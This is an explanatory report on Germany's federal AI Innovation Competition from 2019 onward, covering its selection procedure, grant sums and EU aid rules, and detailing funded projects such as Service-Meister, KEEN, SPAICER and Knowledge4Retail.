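# Germany's federal AI Innovation Competition (KI-Innovationswettbewerb), 2019 onward

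## How the competition chose and paid for its projects

Germany's federal economics ministry opened the KI-Innovationswettbewerb (AI Innovation Competition) funding programme in January 2019 under the title "Künstliche Intelligenz als Treiber für volkswirtschaftlich relevante Ökosysteme" (artificial intelligence as a driver for economically relevant ecosystems). The ministry uses "ecosystem" to mean a network of suppliers, users and researchers in one industry who share a platform, data or standards. Consortia of companies, research institutes and associations, each working under a cooperation agreement, competed for grants to build such platforms. More than 130 consortia applied, and 16 started work in 2020 with a total of about 160 million euros of public money. The ministry, then called the BMWi, became the BMWK in 2021 and the BMWE in 2025.

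### The strategy behind the competition

The competition grew out of the national AI strategy that the federal government (Bundesregierung) adopted in November 2018. The government wanted to strengthen Germany as a place for AI research, make Germany and Europe a leading location for the technology, and so help secure the country's future competitiveness, according to *Mensch und Maschine* (2018), a themed issue from DLR Projektträger, one of the agencies that administer federal research grants. The ministries for research, the economy and labour jointly led the strategy. In *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), its reply to a parliamentary question from the liberal FDP, the government put the strategy's federal cost at about 3 billion euros up to 2025. It expected this money to attract at least as much again from business, science and the German states.

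The FDP members who had asked criticised the vague goals and a budget spread over twelve ministries. They also said that Germany's research was very good but had a transfer problem, because it produced too few start-ups. The government agreed that transfer was needed. According to Hannover Messe's *The German federal government takes AI seriously*, the additional AI money in the 2019 budget included about 230 million euros for moving research into practice, more than 190 million for research and young scientists, and about 55 million for social dialogue, technology assessment, regulation and training. Peter Altmaier, then economics minister, argued that small and medium-sized companies in particular had to start using AI. Much less money was available immediately, as the government had planned 50 million euros for 2019 under a budget line for strengthening AI measures. The 2020 budget added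 about 508 million, which combines spending with authorisations to commit money for later years. Such authorisations probably also explain the gap between the 50 million and the larger sums for 2019.

The federal government's *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019) describes the competition's task within the strategy as bringing AI into practical use. Under the same heading, the research ministry ran its own contest, in which 11 universities and research institutes had one year to design a chip that would detect irregular heartbeats in ECG data accurately and with as little energy as possible. Those results could be measured, but the economics ministry wanted platforms that would change how whole industries work, which are much harder to score. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and a partner in several winning projects, described the goal as model projects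 significant enough to stimulate entire sectors.

BMWi's *Entwicklung digitaler Technologien* (2020), a brochure on the ministry's digital programmes, makes the economic case for funding such platforms with taxes. Digital technologies have short innovation cycles, so companies that develop them close to the market run a high risk. A grant lowers that risk, and the results benefit the economy well beyond the companies that receive the money. Knowledge4Retail, one of the ministry's examples, set out to build an open-source platform with detailed digital models of retail branches. The platform was meant to reduce the time and money retailers spend on introducing AI, and to give small IT firms with a single specialised product access to the retailers' systems through open standards. These wider benefits depend on participation from outside the consortium, without which the grant mainly subsidises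 the consortium's own members.

*Förderprogramm „Entwicklung digitaler Technologien“ (2022 bis 2026)* (2022), the BMWK notice that set the rules for later funding, states that market power goes to those who build strong cooperation communities and set binding standards across industries, and that new platforms often succeed or fail depending on whether they reach a critical mass of participants early. This helps explain why the ministry wanted large consortia and associated partners, organisations that take part in a project without receiving grant money.

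### From more than 130 applicants to 16 projects

A week before the awards, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) described the procedure to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The call opened on 25 January 2019 and drew 130 applications. The 35 best concepts entered a competition phase that ran until 16 August. The government then intended to fund 16 projects in an implementation phase from 2020 to 2022 or 2023, based on an independent review of the resulting proposals.

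| Stage | Consortia | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, from 25 January 2019 | 130 | – | 100% |
| Competition phase, to 16 August 2019 | 35 | 27% | 27% |
| Awards, 19 September 2019 | 16 | 46% | 12% |

Most official accounts give the number of applicants as "more than 130", so the true success rates for the first cut and for the whole contest are slightly lower. The first cut eliminated a much larger share of applicants than the second. A consortium that survived it had a nearly even chance of a grant, so writing a detailed plan was a reasonable use of effort.

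That work was the purpose of the competition phase. According to BMWi, the consortia had to provide evidence that their ideas were feasible, identify obstacles, and prepare for a quick start. They also used the time to draw up detailed roadmaps and recruit strong partners. The ministry therefore judged an idea in the first round, and a plan and the consortium that would carry it out in the second.

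For the published criteria in detail one has to turn to the 2022 notice, which governs later calls and may differ from the 2019 call in wording and weight. Under it, reviewers judge proposals on five points:

- the idea, including its originality, its scientific quality and its use of open interfaces
- feasibility, including the work plan, data security, and legal and ethical questions
- the consortium, including whether it covers the whole value chain and involves users, SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises in the EU's definition) and young companies
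- market and application potential, including whether others can adopt the solution
- sustainability

At least two independent experts assess each proposal in writing. The most promising consortia then defend their ideas before a panel of ministry officials, outside reviewers and staff of the project management agency, which handles applications and grants for the ministry. The ministry makes the final decision and may weigh its own technology priorities and the available budget alongside the reviewers' ranking. The first four points fit what the ministry wrote about the 2019 contest fairly well. It is less certain whether sustainability already had its own heading in 2019.

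Ulrich Nussbaum, state secretary in the ministry, presented the awards in Berlin on 19 September 2019, at the opening of an exhibition and networking space for digital research. eco, the association of the German internet industry, described the event in *Service-Meister Announced as Winner of German AI Innovation Competition* (2019). eco led one of the winners, Service-Meister, a platform for industrial maintenance. Another winner was FabOS, an open operating system for factories, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2019), a partner in the project.

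Winning the competition did not yet secure a grant. The ministry's announcement, which appears in *BMWi Innovationswettbewerb „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2019) in the housing trade magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute, describes the 16 projects only as "nominated" for the implementation phase. DFKI expected its projects to begin in January 2020, whereas the Dresden partners in KEEN, a project for the process industry, expected their funding from April. Under the 2022 rules, a consortium with a successful outline must still file a formal application with its budget, and the ministry completes its checks only after that. A similar step in 2019 would explain both the word "nominated" and the different starting dates.

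The government told parliament a week before the winners were announced that it would fund 16 projects, and it repeated the number in its November report. The ministry used it again in 2020, and DFKI, itself a winner, also counted 16. Universität Paderborn's *Paderborner Forscher überzeugen mit einem Konzept für einen Marktplatz für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that Altmaier announced "10" winners on 19 September, but this figure is most likely a mistake. The university does not explain it, and it matches no stage of the procedure.

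It is less clear when the ministry settled on 16 projects. The government replied to parliament on 12 September, less than four weeks after the competition phase ended. Either the reviewers worked quickly or the ministry had decided beforehand how many projects it could afford, and the wording of the reply is consistent with both.

The 16 projects covered eight loosely defined fields: construction, health, retail, agriculture, mobility, production and process engineering, smart living (networked technology in homes), and quantum computing. SPEAKER, a platform for German-made voice assistants, competed in the retail category, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Language assistance made in Germany*, although companies in almost any industry might want a voice assistant. Quantum computing is a technology rather than an industry. The ministry also planned accompanying research on problems that all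 the projects shared: data management, technical standards, ethics and law, and above all business models that could survive without grants.

### What the money bought

In July 2020 BMWi put the funding for the 16 projects at about 160 million euros for about 250 partners. On average, each project had 15 to 16 partners and received about 10 million euros, or about 0.64 million euros per partner. The total was roughly a twentieth of the 3 billion euros for the whole AI strategy.

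Figures in the same brochure show that the competition differed from Smarte Datenwirtschaft (smart data economy), a more conventional programme the ministry ran in the same years.

| | KI-Innovationswettbewerb, first call | Smarte Datenwirtschaft |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 16 | 20 |
| Partners | about 250 | 92 |
| Funding | about €160 million | about €45 million |
| Funding per project | €10 million | €2.25 million |
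| Partners per project | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Funding per partner | €0.64 million | €0.49 million |

The average project in the competition received more than four times as much as one in the older style, but most of the difference went to additional partners. It had 16 partners instead of five, which makes coordination harder, and each partner received only about 30 percent more. The ministry's 2022 rules for ecosystem projects set a budget of 10 to 15 million euros and between 8 and 15 funded partners, unless a particular call provides otherwise. The average 2019 project would have been at the lower end of that budget range and slightly over the limit on partners.

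Projects also had associated partners, which took part without funding. ForeSight, a smart living project, had 17 consortium members at the time of the award, and more than two dozen other companies, associations and research institutes had offered to join without funding. SPAICER, which worked on making factories more resistant to disruption, had 39 associated partners, according to the science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. These numbers are only weak evidence of interest, because an associated partner puts no grant money at risk and may contribute very little.

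The figure of 160 million euros also dates from the first months of the projects. It is the amount the ministry had set aside for the grants, and the consortia may have drawn a different sum in the end. It covers only the implementation phase and excludes any money the ministry paid the 35 consortia for their planning in 2019.

### Who pays which share

The ministry covered only part of the projects' costs. EU law restricts subsidies to companies because they can distort competition between member states. For research, it sets a maximum aid intensity, which is the share of a company's eligible costs that public money may cover. Eligible costs include staff, wear on equipment during the project, contract research and overheads. The limit falls as the work gets closer to the market, from 50 percent for industrial research, which seeks new knowledge for future products, to 25 percent for experimental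 development, which turns existing knowledge into prototypes and pilots.

Bonuses can raise these rates. A medium-sized company may receive 10 percentage points more and a small one 20. Companies that cooperate may receive a further 15 points if at least one of them is an SME and none bears more than 70 percent of the costs. A company can also receive the same 15 points by working with a research organisation that bears at least 10 percent of the costs and keeps the right to publish its results, or by publishing the results widely, for instance as open-source software. The total may not exceed 80 percent.

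Suppose a company has 1 million euros in eligible costs, 600,000 for industrial research and 400,000 for experimental development, and earns the cooperation bonus by working with a university.

| Company | Industrial research | Experimental development | Highest possible grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 65% | 40% | €550,000 |
| Medium-sized | 75% | 50% | €650,000 |
| Small | 80% (85% before the ceiling) | 60% | €720,000 |

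The small company would still have to pay 280,000 euros itself. The large company could not receive the full sum in the table and would get 500,000 euros at most, because the ministry's own rule in the 2022 notice limits companies to between 25 and 50 percent of total eligible costs and allows exceptions only for SMEs. Universities and other research organisations can receive up to 100 percent for their non-commercial work, although those that charge on a cost basis must contribute at least 10 percent.

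These rates come from the 2022 notice, but those under the earlier framework, which ran from 2019 to 2022, were probably similar. BMWK took the rates from Article 25 of the EU's General Block Exemption Regulation, which lets governments pay certain kinds of aid without asking the European Commission to approve each case. The regulation dates from 2014, so its limits already applied to the ministry in 2019. These are maximum rates, and the ministry may have granted individual companies less.

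The ministry spent about the same on KEEN and KI-Marktplatz, but companies put considerably more of their own money into KEEN. On the day of the awards, TU Dresden (2019) announced that KEEN would probably receive 10 million euros from the ministry and that industry partners would add 7.5 million, making the public share 57 percent. *AI Marketplace*, a statement by the International Data Spaces Association, lists 11 million euros from the ministry and 5 million from the partners for KI-Marktplatz, a marketplace for AI in product development. The public share there was 69 percent. If, for illustration, research institutes received their full costs and companies 40 percent of theirs, the institutes accounted for a little under 30 percent of the work in KEEN and almost half in KI-Marktplatz.

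The government intended each federal euro spent on its AI strategy as a whole to bring in at least one more from elsewhere. Neither project reached that ratio. KEEN's partners added 75 cents per public euro, and KI-Marktplatz's partners added 45. The funding rules make a shortfall almost unavoidable, because a consortium cannot match the public money when its universities receive full funding and its small companies receive 60 to 80 percent. Yet these are the partners the ministry most wanted to include. Investment after a grant ends could still close the gap.

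Grants also varied in size. SDaC, a platform for the construction industry led by KIT, received 6.4 million euros from the ministry, according to KIT's *Data Management in the Construction Sector by Means of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). That is well below the average grant of 10 million, which KEEN's matched exactly. Partners' shares within a consortium can vary just as widely. Universität Paderborn put the grant for KI-Marktplatz, which had 20 partners, at 11.5 million euros, slightly above IDSA's figure. The university was to receive 2.5 million of that, about four times what the average partner in the competition got.

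### Two further calls in 2020

The ministry had designed its funding framework to let it publish calls at short notice, in line with current technology, political priorities and available funds. It did so twice in the first half of 2020. In February it opened the competition's second call, which covered construction and digital building models; sustainability and quality management; the environment and agriculture; and financial services and data sovereignty (owners' control over how their data is used). Construction and agriculture had featured in the first round, but finance was new.

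A third call followed in May, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, for AI and networked data technologies to prevent as well as manage infectious diseases and other crises that threaten the economy. The ministry's two aims were a more resilient economy and better protection of public health. In 2019 consortia had built their proposals around an industry and its customers. The third call was instead organized around a type of emergency, and the eventual users could as easily be public authorities as companies.

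The ministry's 2020 entry on the competition lists the themes of these two calls but not the winners or the sums granted. The 16 projects and 160 million euros cover only the first call, so the total cost of the competition must also include whatever the ministry granted in the other two.

The state of Baden-Württemberg has a separate programme of the same name. In July 2020, the state's economics ministry invited single companies to propose projects under this programme (Wirtschaftsministerium Baden-Württemberg, *KI-Innovationswettbewerb Baden-Württemberg für einzelbetriebliche Vorhaben*, 2020).

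## Service-Meister: an AI platform for industrial maintenance

Service-Meister ("service master"), one of the 16 winners, set out to help technicians maintain and repair industrial machines with AI. German manufacturers increasingly earn money from services as well as machines. According to Fraunhofer ISST's *AI-based service ecosystem for technical service in industry 4.0*, servicing a modern plant takes more knowledge than any one technician has, and sometimes more than a whole company has. Skilled technicians are also scarce. Much of what experienced technicians know is unwritten, so their employer loses it when they retire, and other companies with similar machines can't use it.

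The partners wanted less skilled workers to handle complex repairs with the help of chatbots and other digital advisers. They also wanted to put service knowledge on a platform that many companies could use. A company can use its own records to help its technicians, but a shared platform is harder to build because companies may be reluctant to let others see how their machines fail.

### The consortium and its funding

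eco led the consortium, although Hannover Messe's *New AI platform digitalizing the mid-sized sector* credits USU, a software company near Stuttgart, with leading the development of the concept. Both can be true if USU shaped the technical idea and eco coordinated the partners. Work began on 1 January 2020 and was due to end in December 2022, but an extension carried the project into 2023.

inovex's *The 'Service-Meister' Project*, by one of the software firms in the consortium, counts 15 members. A 2023 account, eco's *Service-Meister*, lists only 13: six companies, five universities and research institutes, eco itself and the Trusted Cloud association. The list omits KEB and Open Grid Europe, two industrial companies that took part in the practical work. Adding them gives 15.

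eco, inovex and Fraunhofer ISST all acknowledge the ministry's funding without giving the amount. Service-Meister had about as many partners as the average project, so its grant may have been near the average of 10 million euros, though individual grants varied widely.

*Service-Meister Project Successful in German Ministry AI Innovation Competition* (eco, 2019) lists 25 associated partners, including IBM, Bosch and FabOS, another competition winner. By 2022, eco counted 70.

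### The speedboat projects

The partners did the practical work in small sub-projects called speedboats. In each one, an industrial company brought a service problem and a software firm built a solution. The research institutes were to take up the requirements that emerged and make their own findings usable for the companies. eco's *AI Project Service-Meister is Launched* (2020) describes this as one of the project's challenges.

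The project began with six speedboats, or use cases. Atlas Copco was still listed among the industrial partners in March 2022, but the 2022 edition of eco's *Service-Meister* account omits it and lists five speedboats. The project was then extended to add a speedboat with ESW, a manufacturer of metal and plastic parts. It therefore ended with six speedboats, and seven industrial companies took part in total.

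| Industrial company | Software partner | Task |
|---|---|---|
| KROHNE (measuring instruments) | inovex | Recognise faults from flow meter data |
| TRUMPF (machine tools) | USU | Predict when machines need maintenance |
| Würth (tools and fastenings) | grandcentrix | Detect damage automatically |
| KEB (automation technology) | unknown | unknown |
| Open Grid Europe (gas pipelines) | unknown | unknown |
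| Atlas Copco (assembly equipment), original partner only | USU | Monitor quality in car assembly |
| ESW (metal and plastic parts), joined for the extension | inovex, with the technical university BHT Berlin | Sort fault reports and find similar past cases |

eco's *Service-Meister Presents Platform Architecture* (2020) places Open Grid Europe among the software partners, but eco's other accounts treat it as an industrial company with a service problem of its own. That is more plausible for a pipeline operator.

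The KROHNE speedboat is the best documented of the original six. KROHNE's flow meters monitor, among other things, how much drinking water passes through a supply network. Mineral deposits and dirt clog the lines, and an unnoticed fault can interrupt the water supply or stop a factory for days. Technicians used to search for such faults by hand.

inovex's *KROHNE Messtechnik GmbH Real-time detection of anomalies in measuring instruments* describes a system in three parts. A connector records the sensor data and passes it on. A detection component reduces this stream to a set of characteristic values, from which a trained model works out the state of the meter. It can distinguish, for example, a short circuit, air bubbles in the water and a blocked line. The last component sends the result to a dashboard, where a technician sees it in real time.

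inovex trained the model on sensor data that it already had, using automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries out different kinds of model and settings and selects among them. AutoML takes over part of a data scientist's job, which matters to a smaller firm that does not employ one. The firm still needs suitable data. A model that has learned to recognise air bubbles will not necessarily recognise a different fault, and inovex would retrain or extend it for other uses.

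TRUMPF aimed to detect problems before a machine stopped. The machine sends diagnostic data to a cloud platform, where software assesses the machine's condition and prepares part of the maintenance order. Feedback on whether the repair worked improves later assessments. TRUMPF and USU also planned to analyse changes in machine noise.

These predictions are worth more to TRUMPF under its pay-per-part model. *How SMEs Succeed with AI & Standards* (2022), by eco's project lead Timmermann, explains that customers pay an agreed price for each part a laser cutting system produces instead of buying the system. TRUMPF therefore loses income directly when the machine stands still. TRUMPF had introduced this model by 2022, but it is unclear how much the speedboat contributed to the change.

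Würth had been making its own power tools for about two years when Timmermann wrote. It analysed data to recommend tools better suited to a user's work, and hoped to later use an app to load individual settings onto the tools. It also developed automated damage detection with grandcentrix, but eco does not say what kind of data this uses.

Atlas Copco's problem was quality on car assembly lines, including the quality of bonded joints. Engineers traditionally use failure mode and effects analysis, listing the ways a process can go wrong and the consequences of each. USU worked with Atlas Copco to turn this method into a service that runs on production data.

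### From a fault report to a repair

ESW supplies the car, commercial vehicle and construction industries. It had moved its maintenance records from paper to Excel, and inovex and BHT Berlin then helped it replace the spreadsheets with an AI ticket system. A ticket is a digital record of a fault that stays open until someone has dealt with it. DIZ's *Service-Kompass*, a white paper from a digital innovation centre in Baden-Württemberg, describes how the system handles a case:

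1. A machine develops a fault, and its operator describes the problem in ordinary language.
2. A language-processing model picks out the relevant details and compares them with about 18,000 earlier maintenance cases.
3. The system classifies the fault and assigns it to a team, such as the electricians or the mechanics.
4. The technician receives repair reports and remedies from similar cases, often with a specific recommendation.
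5. The technician repairs the machine. Team leaders can filter the records to see which faults keep coming back.

The AI therefore works between the report and the repair, in steps 2 to 4. A wrong classification in step 3 can send an electrician to a mechanical fault and keep the machine idle longer. According to inovex, the operator receives the category as a suggestion and can catch such a mistake, but DIZ describes the assignment as automatic.

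An experienced technician will probably recognise a bad recommendation in step 4, which reduces the harm it does. But the project was meant mainly for people with less training, who are more likely to follow it. How well the system works for them depends on how often its recommendations are right and whether the technician can see the old cases they are based on. ESW's technicians can at least read the earlier reports.

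The project's general design covered more of the process than ESW's system. dotmagazine's *Building Blocks for Technical Service 4.0*, written by members of the project team, divides a service case into six segments. In the first, software detects from machine data that a repair is needed, so a ticket can be opened before anyone notices a fault. Later, the technician on site can discuss the problem with a chatbot, and another tool can write the service report.

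### How the single solutions were to become a platform

The partners planned to rebuild the speedboats' results as "AI building blocks" that other companies could use. Each block is software with a defined function and a published interface, so a company can replace it or combine it with others. The ticket block, for example, accepts requests by email, telephone or call centre, converts them into a common format, classifies them and adds suggestions. A company could use it alone or connect it to the fault-detection block, which would then open tickets automatically. The team expected to have a block for each of the six segments by autumn 2021, and companies would later be able to book services for each segment separately on the platform.

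Blocks from different suppliers can be connected only if machines are described in the same way. Timmermann pointed to the asset administration shell, a standard digital description of a machine that can hold its manuals, sensor readings and live data. A company can choose which parts to share. Fraunhofer ISST contributed a connector for exchanging data between companies, and the consortium could use it free of charge during the project.

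The project's catalogue listed 11 services by 2022 and 13 by 2023. The entries are standardised descriptions of AI tools and how they fit into a service process, though eco calls the services generally usable. A company that finds a suitable entry may still need a software firm to adapt the tool to its machines and data. Timmermann had promised that the project would make all results openly available, but inovex offers its blueprints for the KROHNE system, which it built with free software libraries, only on request.

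Companies that do not know where to start can use a German-language analysis tool. They answer questions about each step of their service process, and the tool shows where they could improve and points them to matching entries in the catalogue.

The consortium also linked its work to Gaia-X, a European project that develops common rules and open software that let companies exchange data while keeping control of it. eco was already developing basic software for Gaia-X. With the company deltaDAO, the consortium published two applications in a demonstration catalogue: the fault detection system from KROHNE and inovex, and the damage detection system from Würth and grandcentrix. The catalogue's portal also handles contracts and costs. Users pay for the computing power and storage they need. Companies that help run the network can earn money from it, whereas on a conventional marketplace a single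 operator usually keeps all the transaction fees.

Two applications in a demonstration catalogue are far less than the platform the partners had planned in 2019. They made software easier to share, but not service knowledge. ESW's system is useful because it can search ESW's own 18,000 cases. Another manufacturer could adopt the software but would need its own repair history, and a small company may have too few cases or no record of them. KROHNE was better placed to spread knowledge between companies, because many waterworks use the same type of meter and a model trained on one fault could in principle help all of them.

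### Results and later use

The accounts by eco, inovex, Fraunhofer ISST and DIZ give no accuracy rates, measured savings of time or money, or user numbers for any Service-Meister application. Accuracy figures must exist for KROHNE's system, because it stored every trained model with its evaluation results, but inovex reports only that the prototype was still being evaluated. The project's final reports could provide the missing figures. Grant recipients often deposit such reports with TIB, the German national library of science and technology in Hanover, but it is unclear whether TIB holds any from Service-Meister.

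DIZ writes that ESW now creates maintenance orders faster, with better data and less typing, but gives no figures. According to the same white paper, a comparable AI agent at Transaction-Network, which runs a service platform for machine builders, shortened the first stage of handling a service request by up to 40 percent. "Up to" suggests a best case, but the example shows that companies can measure this kind of benefit. Comparing repairs by less experienced technicians with and without AI advice would have tested the project's main idea.

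eco did publish large figures about AI in general. In 2020 it cited its own study, according to which AI could add more than 13 percent to Germany's economic output by 2025, about 488 billion euros, if companies used it across the board. This was a forecast for the whole economy and is no measure of what Service-Meister achieved.

When the project won its grant, inovex (2019) reported that hundreds of customers in the water industry already used KROHNE's data platform. KROHNE wanted to expand it to as many as 10,000 companies and sell licences for the new AI modules. KROHNE said it had just over 10,000 customers in that industry, so the target was nearly all of them.

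The cooperation led to a product. inovex's *Eine IIoT-Plattform für mehr Sicherheit und Effizienz* (2022) traces the idea for a new KROHNE platform to Service-Meister. The platform collects readings from flow meters over the mobile network and helps water companies find leaks. inovex does not say how many customers use it or whether KROHNE sells any AI modules under licence.

The clearest evidence of everyday use comes from ESW, which dropped its old Excel solution completely after testing the ticket system with its maintenance experts. DIZ's white paper is undated but cites work from 2024, so it describes the system at least a year after the project's extension began. ESW is the only user named in these accounts that was not an original industrial partner. But it joined as part of a funded project, with help from a software firm and a university, so its example is weak evidence of whether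 other companies would adopt the tools on their own. And eco did not report that any of the 70 associated partners had installed a tool.

According to eco's *AI for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs)*, in August 2026 eco still offered the analysis tool, the service catalogue, a five-week online course in German, a curriculum, a programme for training instructors and videos on the six steps of a service case. Most of the material was free. The Gaia-X catalogue, which eco still called a demo, was also available.

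## What the other projects built and what remains of it

The first call funded 15 projects besides Service-Meister. The table lists them, with a dash where a detail is unknown.

| Project | Field | Lead or known partners | Grant | Main product | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEN | Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | TU Dresden | about €10 million | Process models, data platform | Papers, shared data, three labs |
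| SPAICER | Manufacturing | DFKI (lead) | – | Services against disruptions | Nothing traceable |
| Knowledge4Retail | Retail | team neusta, dm, DFKI | – | Digital models of shops | Open-source code |
| SPEAKER | Voice assistants | Fraunhofer IIS and IAIS (leads) | – | Speech modules for companies | Final report, successor project |
| SDaC | Construction | KIT (lead) | €6.4 million | Data platform | – |
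| KI-Marktplatz | Product development | Universität Paderborn | €11–11.5 million | Marketplace for AI | – |
| FabOS | Production | KIT, DFKI | – | Operating system for factories | – |
| ForeSight | Smart living | – | – | – | – |
| REIF | Food | – | – | – | – |
| IIP-Ecosphere | Production | – | – | – | – |
| PlanQK | Quantum computing | – | – | – | – |
| AIQNET, CLINIC 5.1, EMPAIA, Telemed5000 | Health | – | – | – | – |

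Accounts differ on the number of winners. Hannover Messe counts 15 instead of 16, without explaining the difference. Bortz, Dadhe and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Process Industries*, count 26 projects, probably because they include those from the two calls of 2020.

### KEEN: models of chemical plants

KEEN brought together 20 partners to test AI in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. Fraunhofer ITWM's *Project KEEN* lists Bayer, Covestro, Evonik and Merck as users, and ABB and KROHNE as technology providers. KROHNE also worked on Service-Meister. Bortz and his co-authors, who were members of the consortium, summed up the results in a special journal issue with 20 papers from the project.

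Chemical companies collect enormous amounts of data. Air Liquide, another partner, gathers 3.5 billion data points a day. But in many of KEEN's applications, the main obstacle was a lack of sufficiently rich data. A plant that runs steadily produces similar readings every day, and a model trained on them learns little about other conditions. Many readings also rise and fall together. Plants feed some material back into earlier stages, which makes it hard to tell causes from effects. Operators also do not record every intervention. The problem was still on the agenda when the project ended. DECHEMA's *Abschlusskonferenz des BMWK-geförderten Projektes KEEN* (2023) lists AI and "small data" as the subject of the first talk on results.

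The partners therefore combined data with what chemists and engineers already knew. Some worked on predicting how substances behave in mixtures, which engineers need to know to design separation equipment. A central quantity is the activity coefficient, which measures how far a substance in a mixture departs from ideal behaviour. Laboratories have measured it for only a few of the possible mixtures, so a table with a row for each dissolved substance and a column for each solvent would be mostly empty.

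A method called matrix completion fills the gaps. It gives every substance and every solvent a short list of numbers, called features, and estimates each cell from the two lists that belong to it. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

ln γᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢₖvⱼₖ

Here γᵢⱼ is the activity coefficient of substance i in solvent j, the u values are the features of the substance, the v values are those of the solvent, and k is the number of features. The software fits the features to the measured cells and uses them to calculate the empty ones. With 200 substances, 200 solvents and four features each, it learns only 1,600 numbers to estimate the coefficients of 40,000 mixtures. KEEN's researchers added physical knowledge to the method and extended it to cover changes in temperature. Bortz and colleagues report that predictions improved significantly without extra experiments, but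 they give no error rates in their overview.

For running plants, the researchers found hybrid models the most promising. These start from a mechanistic model, which calculates a plant's behaviour from physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy. A machine learning model trained on measurements from the real plant then corrects the errors. The correction is unreliable in conditions that the training data did not cover, and a controller that acts on a wrong prediction can waste energy or even cause danger. The researchers reduced this risk by fading out the correction. In simplified form:

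prediction = f(x) + w(x) · g(x)

x stands for the current operating conditions, f for the mechanistic model and g for the learned correction. The weight w is 1 where there was enough training data and falls to 0 outside that region. An algorithm called a one-class support vector machine estimates where the region ends. Outside it, the controller uses only the simpler mechanistic model, so it may perform worse. For a distillation column, the researchers therefore kept checking the model against new measurements and extended the region wherever the predictions proved accurate.

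In batch production, a plant goes through phases such as heating and cooling, and software had to recognise the current phase from sensor readings. Several approaches worked on synthetic data but performed less well on data from real plants, which is a reason for caution about other results from simulations. Researchers from two KEEN partners, ABB and Fraunhofer ITWM, co-wrote *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), which used a well-known simulated chemical plant to study how deep learning detects abnormal behaviour. Methods that find faults in this simulation still need to be tested in a real plant.

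KEEN also developed tools for engineers' desk work, which depended less on real plants. For steam methane reforming, a way of making hydrogen, researchers trained a fast approximate model on the results of a slower simulation, so an engineer could change a setting and see the effect at once. For drawings of a plant's pipes and instruments, the partners used a standard format called DEXPI, which lets software read a drawing as a network of connected parts. One neural network learned common patterns from existing drawings and flagged likely mistakes while an engineer was drawing. Another suggested the next component. Both ran as prototypes in Plant Engineer, a drawing program from X-Visual Technologies.

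A good recommendation helps only if operators trust it. Researchers in KEEN asked participants to rate descriptions of invented AI products. All groups had more confidence in a product when its AI was described as supporting people than when it was described as controlling or deciding. The type of product influenced acceptance most, and whether participants were experts influenced it least. The study is weak evidence of how operators would behave, because reading a description is very different from following a system's advice to change a running process.

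The project ended in March 2023, according to TU Dresden's *AI-incubator-labs in the process industry*. Besides the papers, the partners left a prototype platform in Dresden, where they share data sets, and a common scheme for describing them. They also set up three "incubator labs" to bring the methods to companies and students. The lab in Dortmund began advising SMEs and helped start a machine learning course for engineering students. Industrial partners tested and used software from the lab in Kaiserslautern.

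KEEN aimed to test its methods in real plants wherever possible and to prove their economic benefit. Bortz and colleagues describe several successful demonstrations but give no figures for savings in energy, materials or money. The companies may have kept such figures private, since large chemical manufacturers publish very little about the successes and failures of their AI projects. It is unclear whether any plant still uses a model from KEEN.

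### SPAICER: preparing factories for disruption

SPAICER set out to help manufacturers cope with disruptions from inside and outside the factory. BMWi gives examples of internal disruptions (broken tools, sick employees and stopped production lines) and external ones (late deliveries, shortages of raw materials and trade barriers). DFKI's *SPAICER* leaflet for the 2021 Hannover trade fair adds heatwaves and the Covid-19 pandemic.

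The software was meant to use data to anticipate disruptions and to adapt the production plan when one occurred. The designers wanted to divide the work among software agents, programs that each handle a limited job and exchange information with the others. A manufacturer could then add individual "resilience services" to its existing systems. The partners also planned an ecosystem for sharing data, software and models among companies.

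The make-up of the consortium suggests why sharing could help. DFKI's preliminary list of partners includes Wälzholz, which makes steel strip, and Feintool, which punches precision parts out of metal. If a batch of steel is harder than usual, the steelmaker could measure this before delivery and warn the customer's factory, where an agent could adjust the machine or bring forward a tool change. Without the warning, the customer might notice the problem only when a tool breaks. But the warning also reveals a flaw in the supplier's product, so the supplier needs a good reason to send it.

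It is unclear how far the partners got. BMWi's description, from the project's first year, covers only its aims. Saarland University's *SPAICER* lists the project as completed in 2023 and describes tools for anticipating disruptions, but gives no figures on how often they did so correctly or how much downtime they prevented. Such figures are hard to obtain because serious disruptions are rare, and a factory that avoids one can't easily show that it would otherwise have happened. Smaller problems such as tool wear are frequent enough for a proper test.

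Hannover Messe reported that SPAICER also planned training courses and certificates in resilience. No company, product, published code or follow-up grant can be traced to the project. Some of its tools may still be running in the partners' factories, where outsiders would not see them.

### Knowledge4Retail: digital models of shops

Knowledge4Retail built digital models of shops for use by planning software and robots. According to Technische Universität München's *Knowledge4Retail*, retailers' two main problems were that they did not know the exact, current layout of their stores and had no standard system for combining data about stores, customers and goods. The Austrian research funding agency FFG, which lists an Austrian part of the project, describes the lack of such models as a disadvantage in competing with international online retailers.

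The project called its models "semantic digital twins". An ordinary 3D model shows that there is an object on a shelf, while a semantic model also records that the object is, for example, a bottle of shampoo, and links it to information about the product and its proper place. Kümpel, Mueller and Beetz (2021), in *Semantic Digital Twins for Retail Logistics*, stress that shops, unlike online stores, have to integrate many kinds of data, including locations and product information. According to its *Case study Knowledge4Retail*, the research institute fortiss based its part of the design on the asset administration shell, the standard that Service-Meister's project lead recommended for describing machines. It extended the standard to shops so that applications from different suppliers could use the same description.

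Sensors in a scanning station record the outside of a product, and software builds a 3D model of its shape, colour and texture. The software also reads logos, quantities and nutritional information from the packaging. An object recognition program then learns from the model to identify the product. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leistungsstarke Objekterkennung für vielfältige Anwendungen rund um KI und Robotik* (2023) reports that this last step takes less than an hour per new product, without human help.

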